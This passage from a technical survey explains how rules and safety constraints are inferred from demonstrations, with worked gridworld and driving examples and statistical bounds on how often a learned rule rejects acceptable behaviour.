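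The 95 seconds apparently exclude the time spent building the lattice, which the search takes as an input. The lattice was built with a SAT solver and can be reused in any grid with the same colours.

They also showed why a rule such as "never touch lava", which keeps its meaning when the grid changes, can be safer than a numerical reward. From demonstrations of the simpler task, they learned a reward that led an agent round the lava to a recharge tile. When they removed one recharge tile from the grid, the same reward led the agent through lava.

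This is a single success, with one target rule that was already in the class.

### The narrowest rule always wins

Theorem 1 speeds up the search, but it also implies that a broader rule can never score higher than a narrower one that fits the same demonstrations. Without further limits, the method therefore selects the list of recorded traces, a weakness it shares with language minimality. Suppose a robot makes ten moves in four possible directions, no move ever fails, and the five demonstrations are all different. A random agent produces any given sequence about once in a million attempts, so the list of five has a random rate of about 1 in 210,000 and a score of about 4 × 10²⁶. In the gridworld, the method could not select such a list because the 930 candidates didn't include one.

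A class without lists can still contain rules that are too narrow. If the recharge tile is to the east, a competent robot may never move west. A random agent avoids moving west for ten moves with probability 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%, so after five demonstrations "never move west" scores about 1.8 million. By Theorem 1, "reach the recharge tile and never move west" scores at least as well as "reach the recharge tile". The extra condition only reflects where the tile was, and it would stop the robot from recharging in a grid where the tile is to the west. Reward-based constraint inference compares the demonstrator with a competent agent instead of a random one, which can help with this problem.

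A prior that penalises longer formulas can exclude an extra condition until enough demonstrations support it. If a condition halves the random rate, it multiplies the score by 2ᴺ after N demonstrations. A prior that makes the longer formula 100 times less probable would reject the condition after five demonstrations, when the gain is 32, and accept it after seven, when the gain is 128. However, if every demonstration satisfies the condition, the gain eventually exceeds any fixed penalty, even when the condition is a side effect.

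### Priors over formulas

In the same year, Shah, Kamath and colleagues combined explicit priors with a cruder score that needs no model of the environment (*Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*). Their formulas join clauses with "and". Each clause requires that something always holds, that a subtask eventually gets done, or that one subtask comes before another. Each additional clause doubles the likelihood of a demonstration that satisfies the whole formula. They credit the size principle for this design, which in effect assumes that chance satisfies each clause half the time, independently of the others.

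That assumption can be wrong by a large factor. A fixed order for four subtasks needs six pairwise clauses, so it is given a factor of 64 (2⁶) per demonstration. The correct factor is 24, because a random ordering would be right one time in 24.

The priors are small programs that generate formulas at random. They come in three versions, which generate the ordering clauses as a single sequence, several separate sequences, or branching trees of subtasks. The other two kinds of clause each enter the formula with probability 80%, so this part of the prior favours adding conditions by four to one and does not offset the preference for narrow rules. The main check on that preference is a penalty for violations, set so that one violating demonstration cancels the support of four satisfying ones.

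In a simulated navigation task, Shah and colleagues compared this score with one that treats all formulas consistent with a demonstration as equally likely to produce it. The equal-likelihood score put more weight on simple formulas that ruled out little behaviour, and it recovered less of the true specification.

They also recorded 71 demonstrations of people setting a dinner table with up to eight pieces. With the prior for separate sequences, the model found the correct formula in every case. With the prior for branching trees and all 71 demonstrations, its best formula also required the fork to come before the spoon. People had placed the fork first in 67 of the 71 demonstrations. If they had chosen the order by coin flips, the probability of placing the fork first at least 67 times would be about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. The task did not require this order, which probably came from habit or the layout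 of the room. Improbability under chance can show that a pattern has a cause, but not that the task requires it. A later extension by Shah and colleagues can also learn from negative examples.

### Attempts that fail

A demonstrator can try to follow a rule and fail through bad luck. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, had already addressed this problem with a different comparison between demonstrators and random agents. Their *violation cost* is the smallest number of time steps one would have to delete from a trace for it to satisfy a formula, with later steps counting for less. The method favours formulas with a low cost for the demonstrator and a high cost for a random agent, and trades this difference off against the length of the formula.

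In Kasenberg and Scheutz's first test, the action "try" led to a good state 1% of the time and to a bad state otherwise. The demonstrator wanted the state to be always good and tried at every step, but reached the good state only once in three ten-step demonstrations. When they scored formulas on the states alone, 18 of 20 runs returned "always false", which no trace can satisfy but which tied with the correct formula. When they took the demonstrator's actions into account, all 20 runs found the correct formula.

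Kasenberg and Scheutz's second test used a vacuum-cleaning robot. The intended formula was about vacuuming until the room is clean, but every run of the search returned the shorter "the room is always clean". They argue that this is a better description because it leads to the same behaviour. The formula works well as a goal for a planner, but the room still has dirt in it at the end of each demonstration, so a monitor that enforced the formula would reject every demonstration it was learned from. Although the environment had only 77 states, a run that used the actions took about nine hours.

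The 2018 score has its own trouble with luck. A violating trace multiplies the score by (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is below 1 whenever the demonstrator does better than chance. A failed attempt therefore always counts against the rule, even if every action was sensible and a gust of wind pushed the robot into lava. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, trace the problem to a model that lets an agent's predicted actions depend on events that haven't happened yet. Their replacement, based on *causal entropy*, works backwards from the end of the task:

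1. A finished trace has value θ if it satisfies the rule and 0 if it doesn't.
2. An action's value is the average value of the states it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities.
3. A state's value is the logarithm of the sum of e^(value) over the available actions.
4. The model predicts that the agent picks each action with probability proportional to e^(value).

θ represents how reliably the agent pursues the rule, and the learner adjusts θ to match the observed success rate. Suppose that on the last move one action succeeds with probability 31/32 and another with probability 1/2. With θ = 10, their values are about 9.7 and 5, so under the model the agent is about 109 times as likely to choose the safer action. If the agent chooses that action and the wind then blows the agent off course, the choice is still evidence for the rule.

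Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia tested both models on one failed attempt to reach a recharge tile while avoiding lava. The causal model gave the actual task more than three times the likelihood it gave to "true" or to either half of the task alone. The older model ranked the actual task last of the four.

They then scored eight rules on six demonstrations of the wet-robot task, in a grid where the robot sometimes slipped. One demonstration failed because the robot kept slipping and ran out of time to dry off. The table gives the natural logarithm of each rule's likelihood relative to "true":

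| Rule | Relative log likelihood |
|---|---|
| Avoid lava, recharge, and dry off first | 27 |
| Recharge, and dry off first | 15 |
| Recharge | 5 |
| Avoid lava and recharge | 4 |
| True | 0 |
| Avoid lava, and never recharge while wet | −2 |
| Never recharge while wet | −10 |
| Avoid lava | −22 |

The complete task scored highest despite the failure. "Avoid lava" scored far below "true", although it is narrower and all six robots apparently avoided lava. Under the 2018 score, it would have ranked above "true". In the causal model, a rule's score depends on whether the robots' actions make sense for an agent trying to satisfy it, so a narrower rule no longer scores higher automatically. The model can still overfit, and Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia consider good priors essential for preventing this. They also chose the eight rules by hand and left open how to search for candidates.

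### A penalty for size

*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) added a prior and a search. It minimizes the length of a rule's encoding plus the *surprise* of the demonstrations, which is the negative logarithm of their likelihood under the causal model. When the rules are DFAs, a rule that lists long traces needs many states and transitions, so its long encoding incurs a heavy penalty.

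The search generates its own labelled examples. Suppose the current DFA requires only recharging and avoiding lava, but a wet robot detours to a drying tile when a shorter route leads straight to the recharge tile. The detour is surprising under that DFA, so the algorithm labels the shorter route unacceptable. A SAT-based learner then looks for small DFAs that agree with all the labels so far. If the labels prove unhelpful, the search can go back to an earlier set. The evidence against the shorter route is that the demonstrator chose not to take it. As with Avellaneda and Petrenko's negative traces, nobody has judged it unacceptable.

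With prior knowledge of recharging and lava, the learner found a probable DFA from one incomplete demonstration in fewer than six rounds. Without prior knowledge, but with two complete demonstrations, its largest improvement came at about round 15. The saving in running time was less consistent. In the first test, the search took 353 seconds, compared with 820 for trying DFAs in order of size. In the second, it took 542 seconds, compared with 617. For both methods, the researchers removed blank tiles from the labelled examples and merged repeated colours, which helped by steering the learner away from DFAs that count steps.

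The learned DFAs included the drying rule but differed from the true DFA on some other colour sequences. These differences would barely change an agent's behaviour in that grid, if at all, so the demonstrations couldn't reveal them. Similarly, a robot can't learn to avoid lava from demonstrations in a grid without lava, however the candidate rules are scored.

### People as the baseline

Comparing demonstrations with random behaviour makes every habit look deliberate, because a random agent has no habits. Cuellar, Siu and Shah (2025), in *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration*, tried a baseline made by people instead. Their rules describe how objects are arranged on a table, such as "green objects are east of red ones" or "every blue object touches another blue object".

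The algorithm first finds every pattern of a permitted form that holds in all the arrangements a person demonstrates. It then estimates how likely each pattern was to arise unintentionally. It takes the share of relevant objects that satisfy the pattern in *baseline* arrangements, which were made without the rule, and raises that share to the power of the number of relevant objects in the demonstrations. If the result is below 0.05, the algorithm treats the pattern as intended. The reasoning is the same as for the (1/q)ᴺ score, but applied to objects instead of whole traces.

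The study had 35 participants, who arranged red, green and blue objects on a simulated table where an open box was already in place. Each participant

1. made five arrangements without any instructions,
2. looked at eight prepared arrangements that followed 12 rules, without being told the rules,
3. made eight arrangements that followed the patterns they had noticed,
4. described the patterns in ordinary language and then in the formal language, and
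5. rated two computer-made arrangements, one based on the inferred rules and one based on the rules they had written.

For 20 participants, the baseline was 100 random placements. For the other 15, it was the 100 uninstructed arrangements that the first group had made.

The inferred rules included far more of the original 12 than the participants' own descriptions did:

| Rules | Inferred from arrangements | Ordinary language | Formal language |
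|---|---|---|---|
| Relative positions of the colours (3 rules) | 100% | 94% | 80–86% |
| Each object touches another of its colour (3) | 100% | 83% | 20% |
| Each object sits in a corner formed by its neighbours (3) | 88–91% | 63% | 6–9% |
| Objects are inside the box (3) | 74–88% | 3% | 0–3% |

Participants generally agreed that the arrangement based on inferred rules matched their patterns, and disagreed that the arrangement based on their written rules did. Hardly anyone wrote down that the objects belong in the box, perhaps because it seemed too obvious.

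These results show that the method finds rules that are present, but not how often it adds rules that nobody intended, because Cuellar and colleagues report only how many of the 12 rules the algorithm recovered. The ratings might not reveal extra rules either, because an arrangement that follows a few accidental patterns still looks like the participant's own.

The algorithm probably also infers some rules that people did not intend. With eight arrangements and three relevant objects in each, a pattern that 88% of baseline objects satisfy has an estimated probability of 0.88²⁴, or about 0.047, of holding for every object by chance. This is below the 0.05 cutoff, so the pattern counts as intended. The calculation treats objects as independent, but if one red object touches another, the second also touches the first. The algorithm also checked about 49,000 formulas per person, and the cutoff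 is not adjusted for the number of formulas that could fit by coincidence.

The ratings of the inferred arrangements did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.87), and Cuellar and colleagues conclude that random placement is a reasonable substitute for human baselines. With 35 people, the test could easily have missed a modest difference. Scoring the same arrangements against both baselines would have been more direct, since the results could differ. If most people put objects in the box without being asked, "inside the box" would look like a habit when compared with a human baseline but like a rule when compared with random placement.

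## Inferring prohibitions from rewarding actions the demonstrator avoided

A robot that never moves west seems to be following a rule when compared with a random agent, even if it is only heading for a charger in the east. A learner that knows the demonstrator's reward can find better evidence by looking for higher-reward paths that the demonstrator did not take. Those paths were probably forbidden. Researchers call this approach *inverse constraint learning*.

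### A forgone shortcut

Suppose a robot has to get from S to G on the grid below. It can move up, down, left or right, and each move reduces its total reward by 1.

| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| D | E | F |
| S | X | G |

The robot goes S, D, E, F, G in 4 moves. The only shorter path is S, X, G, which takes 2. If the robot plans well and aims only to minimise the number of moves, the shorter path must break a rule. X is the only cell on that path besides the start and the goal, so X is forbidden.

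Without the reward, the demonstration shows only that S, D, E, F and G are allowed. Any combination of the other four cells could be forbidden, which leaves 16 possible rules. The demonstrator's choice not to take the shortcut eliminates the eight rules that allow X. These include the rule that forbids nothing, which acceptable traces alone could never eliminate.

The demonstration provides no evidence about whether B is prohibited. The shortest path through B takes six moves, so the robot would stay away from B whether or not a rule forbade it. A different task can help, since a robot sent from A to C would go straight through B if that were allowed. Corners are harder to test. Going from D to B takes two moves through either A or E, so a robot can avoid A without taking a longer path.

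The inference also depends on having the right reward. If the robot avoids X because X is muddy, but the assumed reward has no penalty for mud, the learner will mistake a preference for a prohibition.

### Cheaper paths as negative examples

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, turned this reasoning into an algorithm. They assume that the learner knows the cost of every path, how the system moves, and how far the demonstrator may fall short of the best safe path. The algorithm has three steps:

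1. Sample paths that cost less than the demonstration and respect all the known limits, such as the start, the goal and the maximum steering angle.
2. Label each of these paths unsafe.
3. Divide the space into cells and look for sets of forbidden cells that every demonstration avoids and every cheaper path enters at least once.

The algorithm finds the cells that are certainly forbidden by marking each cell safe in turn and checking whether any solution remains. If none does, that cell must be forbidden.

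A path through ten unvisited cells shows only that at least one of them is forbidden, so the algorithm also varies short stretches of a demonstration while keeping the rest fixed. If changing a single point lowers the cost, the new point must be forbidden.

Chou and colleagues tested the value of the cheaper paths on a five-by-five grid with a U-shaped forbidden area. At first there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible rules. The table shows how many remain after each demonstration:

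| Demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the demonstrations alone | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Also using the cheaper paths | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

The last three rules differ on two cells. No task on this grid has a higher-reward path that passes through only one of these cells, so further demonstrations can't show which rule is correct.

The method also cannot establish that the deep interior of a large forbidden area is forbidden. Chou and colleagues prove that if a robot moves at most one metre per step, the method can establish a prohibition only within one metre of the area's edge. Any path that goes deeper has already entered the area, which is enough to explain why the robot avoided it.

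Careless demonstrators weaken the evidence. If the robot's four-move path may cost up to 50% more than the best safe path, the best safe path costs at least 4/1.5, or about 2.7 moves, so the two-move shortcut must still be unsafe. If the robot's path may cost twice as much as the best one, the shortcut could itself be the best safe path, and the demonstration no longer shows that it is unsafe. When people steered a simulated car, the researchers treated paths costing less than 90% of the human's path as certainly unsafe, and lowered the probability that a path was unsafe to zero as its cost approached the human's. A sequel, *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020), also allows some parameters of the cost function to be unknown.

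### The prohibition that best explains the detour

In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) look for the rule that makes the demonstrations most probable, rather than asking which rules are possible. They assume that the reward is known and that the demonstrator usually chooses well. The probability of a path is proportional to e^(reward), and a prohibition sets the probability of some paths to zero. If those paths had a total probability of m, the probability of each remaining path is multiplied by 1/(1 − m), so N demonstrations that respect the prohibition become (1/(1 − m))ᴺ times as likely. This has the same form as the (1/q)ᴺ score for random behaviour, but the baseline is a reward-seeking agent.

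On the three-by-three grid, suppose that each extra move makes a path about 20 times less likely and that no path has more than six moves. Forbidding X rules out paths that held 99.75% of the probability, which makes the demonstration about 400 times as likely. Forbidding B as well makes it only about 1% more likely. In this model, avoiding B is slight evidence that B is forbidden, because a robot that sometimes wanders would occasionally go there. Even a set of 100 demonstrations that avoid B would be only about 2.65 times as likely if B were also forbidden.

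Forbidding something that no demonstrator did can never lower the likelihood of the demonstrations, so without further limits the best rule forbids every action they don't contain. Scobee and Sastry therefore add one prohibition at a time, always choosing the one that rules out the paths with the most total probability, and stop when the next would barely improve the match between predicted and observed paths.

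In a test on a nine-by-nine grid with 100 simulated demonstrations, the algorithm found prohibitions on a cell, an action and a feature of the terrain, but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right, so hardly any agent would have made that move even without the ban.

They also recorded 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle on the floor, and learned the reward from earlier walks across the empty space. The algorithm detected the obstacle from the detours. It left some of the obstacle's cells unmarked because marking the others had already made visits to them unlikely. It also marked three cells where there was no obstacle. A lower stopping threshold might have found the missing cells, but at the risk of marking more cells wrongly.

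### One prohibition, several tasks

A kitchen robot should not break plates, whether it is making toast or washing up. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, use such shared rules to avoid forbidding everything unseen. They assume a known reward for each task and set up a game between two players:

- The policy player learns, for each task, a way of acting that earns as much reward as possible under the current constraint.
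- The constraint player looks at all the tasks together and picks the constraint that best separates the learned behaviour from the demonstrations.

The players alternate. If the policy player finds a rewarding shortcut that no demonstrator used, the constraint player forbids it. Forbidding a shortcut that a demonstrator used in another task would count against the constraint.

For a single task, Kim and colleagues prove that one of the constraints produced in this way leads to a policy that earns at least as much reward as the demonstrator and is at least as safe, up to an error in safety that shrinks with more rounds. The demonstrator has to be safe but need not be optimal. The guarantee covers only the policy's behaviour, so the constraint may still be wrong in places the policy doesn't visit. To determine the constraint completely, their theory requires as many distinct demonstrated policies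 as there are combinations of state and action, which is 36 on a grid with nine cells and four moves. Each must be the best safe policy for its task, and the constraint must reduce the reward it can earn.

Learning from several tasks helped in a simulated maze, where a four-legged robot could walk through the walls but was penalised for it. A constraint learned from one task contained false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Averaging ten separately learned constraints did not help, but learning one constraint from all ten tasks together recovered most of the maze.

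### When the reward is unknown

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that doesn't need to know the reward. It assumes that the hidden rule limits averages, such as how often a robot enters a restricted cell per run. If one safe policy enters the cell twice on average and another six times, a robot that tosses a coin to choose between them enters it four times on average, and any limit that allows both policies also allows four. Every mixture of safe policies is therefore safe. The method measures these averages for each demonstrated policy and accepts any policy whose averages lie in the convex hull of the demonstrated ones.

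This method applies the same tightest-fit idea to averages and does not use forgone rewards. Lindner and colleagues prove that the hull is the largest set a learner can guarantee to be safe without further assumptions. The guarantee requires only that the demonstrations be safe. Whether they are also optimal matters for a separate result, that with enough varied demonstrations the best policy in the hull becomes as good as the best safe policy.

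Whether the method works depends critically on which averages it records. If it records only a robot's average sideways position, the value for a robot that drives into an obstacle lies halfway between the values for one that passes on the left and one that passes on the right. The assumption then fails, because no limit on average position can express "avoid the obstacle".

Kim and colleagues object that a learner confined to mixtures of past behaviour may do very badly on a new task. But in a driving simulator, Lindner and colleagues learned from cars turning left or right at a junction and then rewarded going straight. The resulting policies were safe and, with about 200 demonstrations, earned high rewards. With few demonstrations, the search sometimes found no acceptable policy, and the car stopped before the junction.

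The four approaches make different demands:

| Method | Reward | Demonstrator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chou and colleagues | Known | Safe, and within a known factor of the best | Cells that must be forbidden |
| Scobee and Sastry | Known, or learned from earlier behaviour | Safe, and usually chooses well | Most likely prohibitions, one at a time |
| Kim and colleagues | Known for each task | Safe | Constraint that leads to safe, rewarding behaviour |
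| Lindner and colleagues | Unknown | Safe | Set of policies guaranteed to be safe |

### Learning temporal formulas from forgone rewards

Most of these prohibitions concern single states or actions. Cho, Jang and Park (2025), in *ILCL*, extend the game of Kim and colleagues to rules about order and timing, such as "avoid blue until you have reached green". Their formulas resemble LTLf but use thresholds on measured values as basic conditions. No template is necessary. Each round has three steps:

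1. A genetic algorithm combines and mutates formulas and fits their thresholds. A formula scores zero if any demonstration violates it. Otherwise its score is the share of the earlier policies' traces that it rejects, with a penalty for length.
2. Reinforcement learning trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible while satisfying the best formula. The policy also receives the state of an automaton that tracks the formula, because whether blue is allowed depends on whether the robot has already reached green.
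3. The new policy's traces join the set that the next formula should reject.

After the last round, the method picks the formula whose policy acts most like the demonstrators. It treats the rejected traces as negative examples because they earn high rewards but differ from what the demonstrators did.

Cho and colleagues tested four rules in simulation. For one learned formula per rule, they generated 1,000 traces that satisfied the formula and counted how many broke the true rule:

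| True rule | Demonstrations | Traces that broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoid red, and avoid blue until reaching green | 20 | 1.3% |
| Visit red, green and blue in that order | 20 | 18.5% |
| Press on a surface only between two points | 100 | 0% |
| Keep a peg in contact with the hole and the gripper during insertion | 100 | 11.2% |

These percentages measure overgeneralization among traces that a reward-seeking policy produces. For the second rule, the thresholds may partly explain the overgeneralization. The true rule requires the robot to come within 0.06 of red and 0.04 of blue, whereas the learned formula accepts 0.061 and 0.041. The genetic algorithm gives the same score to any thresholds that accept the demonstrations and reject the same traces, so it does not favour the tighter ones. A policy that moves on as soon as the formula allows may then stop just short of each region.

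The trained policies broke the rules more often than one would expect from the formulas alone. In new environments, the peg policies violated the true rule in 63.3% of runs. Cho and colleagues attribute this partly to the training method, which allows some violations in return for reward, and partly to counting a run as a violation if it breaks the rule at any moment. Five other methods did worse. Their violation rates were above 85.9% on every task, except for one method on the pressing task, where it often got stuck at the start. The researchers also used a learned formula to train a real robot arm, which inserted a peg into holes tilted at 90, 60 and −25 degrees after about four hours of practice for each.

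### Safer behaviour without an explicit rule

Some work from 2026 still learns explicit prohibitions, such as *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026), which includes collision avoidance for a quadcopter. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, drop the explicit constraint. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, instead changes how an agent estimates the future reward of each action. When a classifier classifies a state as unlike the demonstrated ones, the agent receives a penalty, and the algorithm discourages any estimate higher than that of a comparable demonstrated action. This keeps an unexplored shortcut from looking much better than a demonstrated path, but the agent can still learn how to return to familiar states.

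They collected 40 human demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks. The table gives the average reward, followed by the average safety cost. VICRL is an earlier method that infers a probability distribution over explicit constraints.

| Task | No constraint | VICRL | SafeQIL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals | 27.5 / 49.2 | 21.9 / 63.0 | 5.3 / 34.2 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circle within a boundary | 58.8 / 392.2 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 27.1 / 29.3 | 24.3 / 0 |
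| Press buttons | 19.5 / 299.3 | −14.1 / 34.7 | −3.8 / 70.1 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push an object | 1.5 / 245.4 | −9.1 / 55.8 | −0.6 / 57.2 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost by 30% to 92% compared with the unconstrained agent. It also had a lower cost on every task than *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which builds on Scobee and Sastry's likelihood approach. VICRL was safer than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks but earned less reward on all three, though only slightly less on circling. People incurred no cost and earned more than SafeQIL on every task except circling. Another drawback for specification mining is that SafeQIL produces no rule for an engineer to read or correct.

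### States where failure is inevitable

Suppose a car drives towards a wall at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 10 metres to stop. If it is still at full speed 6 metres from the wall, it can't avoid crashing. A careful driver avoids both the crash and the situation that makes it inevitable, so recordings of careful driving can't show which of the two the rule forbids.

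Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, made this argument precise. The *failure set* contains the states in which the system has already failed, such as touching the wall. The *backward reachable tube* contains those states and all the states from which failure is inevitable. Their lemma compares a demonstrator who maximizes some objective while avoiding the failure set with one who maximizes the same objective while avoiding the whole tube. Both have exactly the same best policies, for two reasons:

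- A policy that never fails never enters the tube, because every route from inside the tube leads to failure.
- A policy that never enters the tube never fails, because the tube contains the failure set.

The two demonstrators therefore choose from the same policies, and additional tasks or rewards cannot separate them.

The lemma assumes that runs last long enough for an inevitable failure to happen. A recording that ended one-tenth of a second before the crash would contain a state in the tube. The formal definition also assumes the worst possible wind or other disturbance, so a demonstrator could pass through the tube unharmed in milder conditions.

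A further theorem shows that, under ideal conditions, the game of Kim and colleagues learns a forbidden set that is exactly the tube. The first round has no constraint, and the policy player explores enough to visit every state. The constraint player then takes the ratio of the learner's visits to the demonstrator's in each state. This ratio is infinite in the tube, which the demonstrator never visits, and finite everywhere else, provided the demonstrator visits every state outside the tube at least occasionally.

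That condition is the *full-support* assumption. In the theory it holds because the demonstrator deliberately varies its behaviour as well as seeking reward. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to guarantee in practice, though demonstrations from many tasks together cover more states. Any safe state that no demonstrator visits also gets an infinite ratio, so the learner forbids it. The assumption plays the same role as a complete text in Gold's setting, and the proof does not depend on whether an avoided state would have been rewarding.

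The researchers tested the theory on a simulated car with a position and a heading. Its default forward speed was 0.6, and wind could push it at up to 0.6 along each axis. An agile version could change its speed and its rate of turn by up to 1.5 in either direction, and a less agile version by up to 0.7. The agile car could therefore reverse at 0.9, faster than the wind along either axis, while the other could reverse at only 0.1.

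Both cars had to avoid a circular obstacle of radius 1. For each car, Qadri and colleagues collected demonstrations from about 200 combinations of start and goal, ran the game for five rounds, and compared the learned set with a tube that a numerical solver had computed from the known obstacle. The learned sets looked similar to the computed tubes, and the less agile car had the larger set. For the more agile car, the tube was close to the obstacle. Qadri and colleagues suggest that these methods seemed to recover the true failure set because earlier experiments often used agile systems. They attribute the remaining errors to parts of the space that the 200 tasks did not cover well.

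A controller for the same car can use the larger set directly, because it needs both the wall's location and the point at which to brake. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses Kim and colleagues' game for a similar purpose, to learn functions that help a controller stay within safe states.

### Using the learned rule on a different vehicle

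The tube becomes a problem when the vehicle changes. A car that brakes at 10 metres per second squared needs only 5 metres to stop from 10 metres per second. If it follows a rule learned from the car with weaker brakes, it must stay at least 10 metres from the wall at that speed, although 6 would be safe. It may have to stay even further away, because it must also avoid states from which it can't help entering the weaker car's tube. In some environments, there may be no policy that satisfies the rule.

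In the other direction, a rule learned from a very agile system is close to the failure set. A less agile system can plan around it by taking its own limits into account, without being overly cautious. Qadri and colleagues' assumptions imply that a rule from a moderately agile system would not make it overly cautious either, although they expect too much caution here too. They assume that the less agile system's tube contains the moderately agile system's tube. By their lemma, a safe policy for the less agile system already avoids its own tube, so the inherited rule forbids nothing extra.

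A monitor that checks only the current state and applies the strong car's rule to the weak car will accept a distance of 6 metres at 10 metres per second. By the time it raises an alarm, the weak car can no longer stop in time.

As a remedy, Qadri and colleagues suggest that future work learn a constraint from each of several systems and forbid only the states that all the constraints forbid. If one system's tube lies inside all the others, the result is that tube, so the estimate is only as close to the failure set as the most agile system allows. In the braking example, adding more cars with weak brakes would not help. The prospects are better for rewards, since *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites results showing that demonstrations from two sufficiently different systems can resolve the ambiguity.

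Another option is to learn constraints on features that keep their meaning when the vehicle or its surroundings change. Lindner and colleagues' driving experiment supports this. Their features included crashing and leaving the road, and a constraint learned among very defensive drivers still led to safe driving among very aggressive ones. However, someone had to decide beforehand to record crashes, and that decision supplied part of the rule.

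## Measuring how often a tight specification rejects acceptable behaviour

A tight rule sets its limit at the most extreme behaviour observed, so it rejects any acceptable trace that goes even slightly further. A short argument about ranks gives the average rate of these false rejections without any model of how the traces arise.

### The chance of a new record

The template F[0,6](speed ≤ α) requires a turn's speed to be at most α at some point within six seconds. The tightest α that accepts every recorded turn is therefore the largest of their lowest speeds in that window. A new turn breaks the rule only if its lowest speed in the window is higher than this α.

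Suppose that the n recorded turns and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally probable, and that their values are continuous, so there are no ties. Independent draws from one unchanging source are exchangeable. Each of the n + 1 turns is then equally likely to have the largest value, so the new turn exceeds all the recorded ones, and is rejected, with probability 1/(n + 1). An average rejection rate of 1% therefore requires 99 recorded turns.

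If a rule has k thresholds fitted separately to n traces, a new trace breaks the rule by crossing any one of them. Adding up the chances of crossing each threshold gives a rejection rate of at most k/(n + 1), so a rule with 24 thresholds needs 2,399 traces to guarantee a rate of at most 1%. The actual rate is lower if traces that cross one threshold tend to cross others too.

These rates are per trace. If each trace records one turn and 1% of acceptable traces are rejected, a car that takes 50 turns per drive will raise a false alarm about once every two drives.

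Control engineers know this calculation from the *scenario approach*, in which a designer optimises a design subject to one constraint for each recorded scenario. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, give the bound d/(n + 1) for convex problems with d adjustable numbers. Calafiore (2026), in *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization*, proves a more general version, which works as follows for thresholds:

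1. Add the new trace to the n old ones and fit the tightest rule to all of them.
2. At most k traces hold a record, and removing any other trace leaves the rule unchanged.
3. The new trace can break the old rule only if it is one of those record-holders.
4. By exchangeability, the probability of this is at most k/(n + 1).

The same argument covers any learner whose rule depends on at most d traces and stays the same when any other trace is removed. A solver that picks arbitrarily among several minimal automata may not qualify, because removing a seemingly irrelevant trace could change its pick.

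### From an average to a particular rule

The figure 1/(n + 1) is an average over all the sets of recordings an engineer might have collected. The engineer has only one set, and the rule learned from it may reject acceptable behaviour more often than the average. For independent traces and a single threshold, the chance that the rule's true rejection rate exceeds ε is (1 − ε)ⁿ. With 99 traces, there is a 37% chance that the rate is above 1% and a 5% chance that it is above 3%.

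The table compares the number of traces needed for an average of 1% with the number needed to be 95% confident that a particular rule's rate is at most 1%:

| Thresholds | Average of 1% | 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 299 |
| 5 | 499 | about 910 |
| 24 | 2,399 | about 3,250 |

The last column uses the scenario approach's formula for all the thresholds together. An engineer could instead certify each threshold separately and add up the risks, as Calafiore suggests for cases where some thresholds should get a larger share of the risk than others. With equal shares, certifying 24 thresholds this way would take about 14,800 traces.

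### What counts as one trace

TeLEx learned its speed limit from one Udacity drive, which counts as a single trace no matter how many samples it contains. With n = 1, the rejection rate for other drives is 1/2, so another drive of the same kind has an even chance of breaking the limit. TeLEx's test with 24 blanks also used a single signal, so k/(n + 1) is 24/2 = 12, which guarantees nothing because a rejection rate can't exceed 1.

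Cutting the drive into separate turns gives more traces, but neighbouring turns happen in the same traffic and weather, with the driver in the same mood. Calafiore explicitly excludes such dependent time series from the theory. Even if the turns were exchangeable, the guarantee would apply only to further turns by that driver on that road, and it would no longer hold if the brakes wore out.

Choosing a rule's template after seeing the data weakens the bound on how often the rule rejects acceptable behaviour. Suppose an engineer has 99 turns, tries 50 templates with one threshold each, and keeps the one that looks best. A new turn can break the chosen rule only if it breaks at least one of the 50, so the rank argument gives an upper bound of 50/100 on the rejection rate, not 1/100. Choosing the template on one set of traces and fitting its threshold on another restores the bound for a single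 threshold.

### The error that acceptable traces cannot reveal

Testing a rule on held-out traces checks directly for undergeneralization. If the rule rejects 12 of 400 acceptable traces that the learner never saw, its rejection rate is about 3%.

Overgeneralization has no such test, because "true" gets a perfect score on any number of held-out acceptable traces.

Suppose drivers in two cities always slow to 8 in a turn and otherwise drive identically. One city requires them to slow to 9 or below, and the other has no requirement. The rule α = 12 overgeneralizes in the first city but not in the second. Since the recordings have the same distribution in both cities, no statistic calculated from them can show which city they came from, however many recordings there are.

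The rate of overgeneralization is the share of forbidden traces that the rule accepts, so even defining it requires a source of forbidden traces. Cho and colleagues used traces from reward-seeking policies, and random policies could have given very different figures. An engineer can calculate how much behaviour a formula allows, but that calculation doesn't show how much of the allowed behaviour is forbidden.

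### Known targets and distances between formulas

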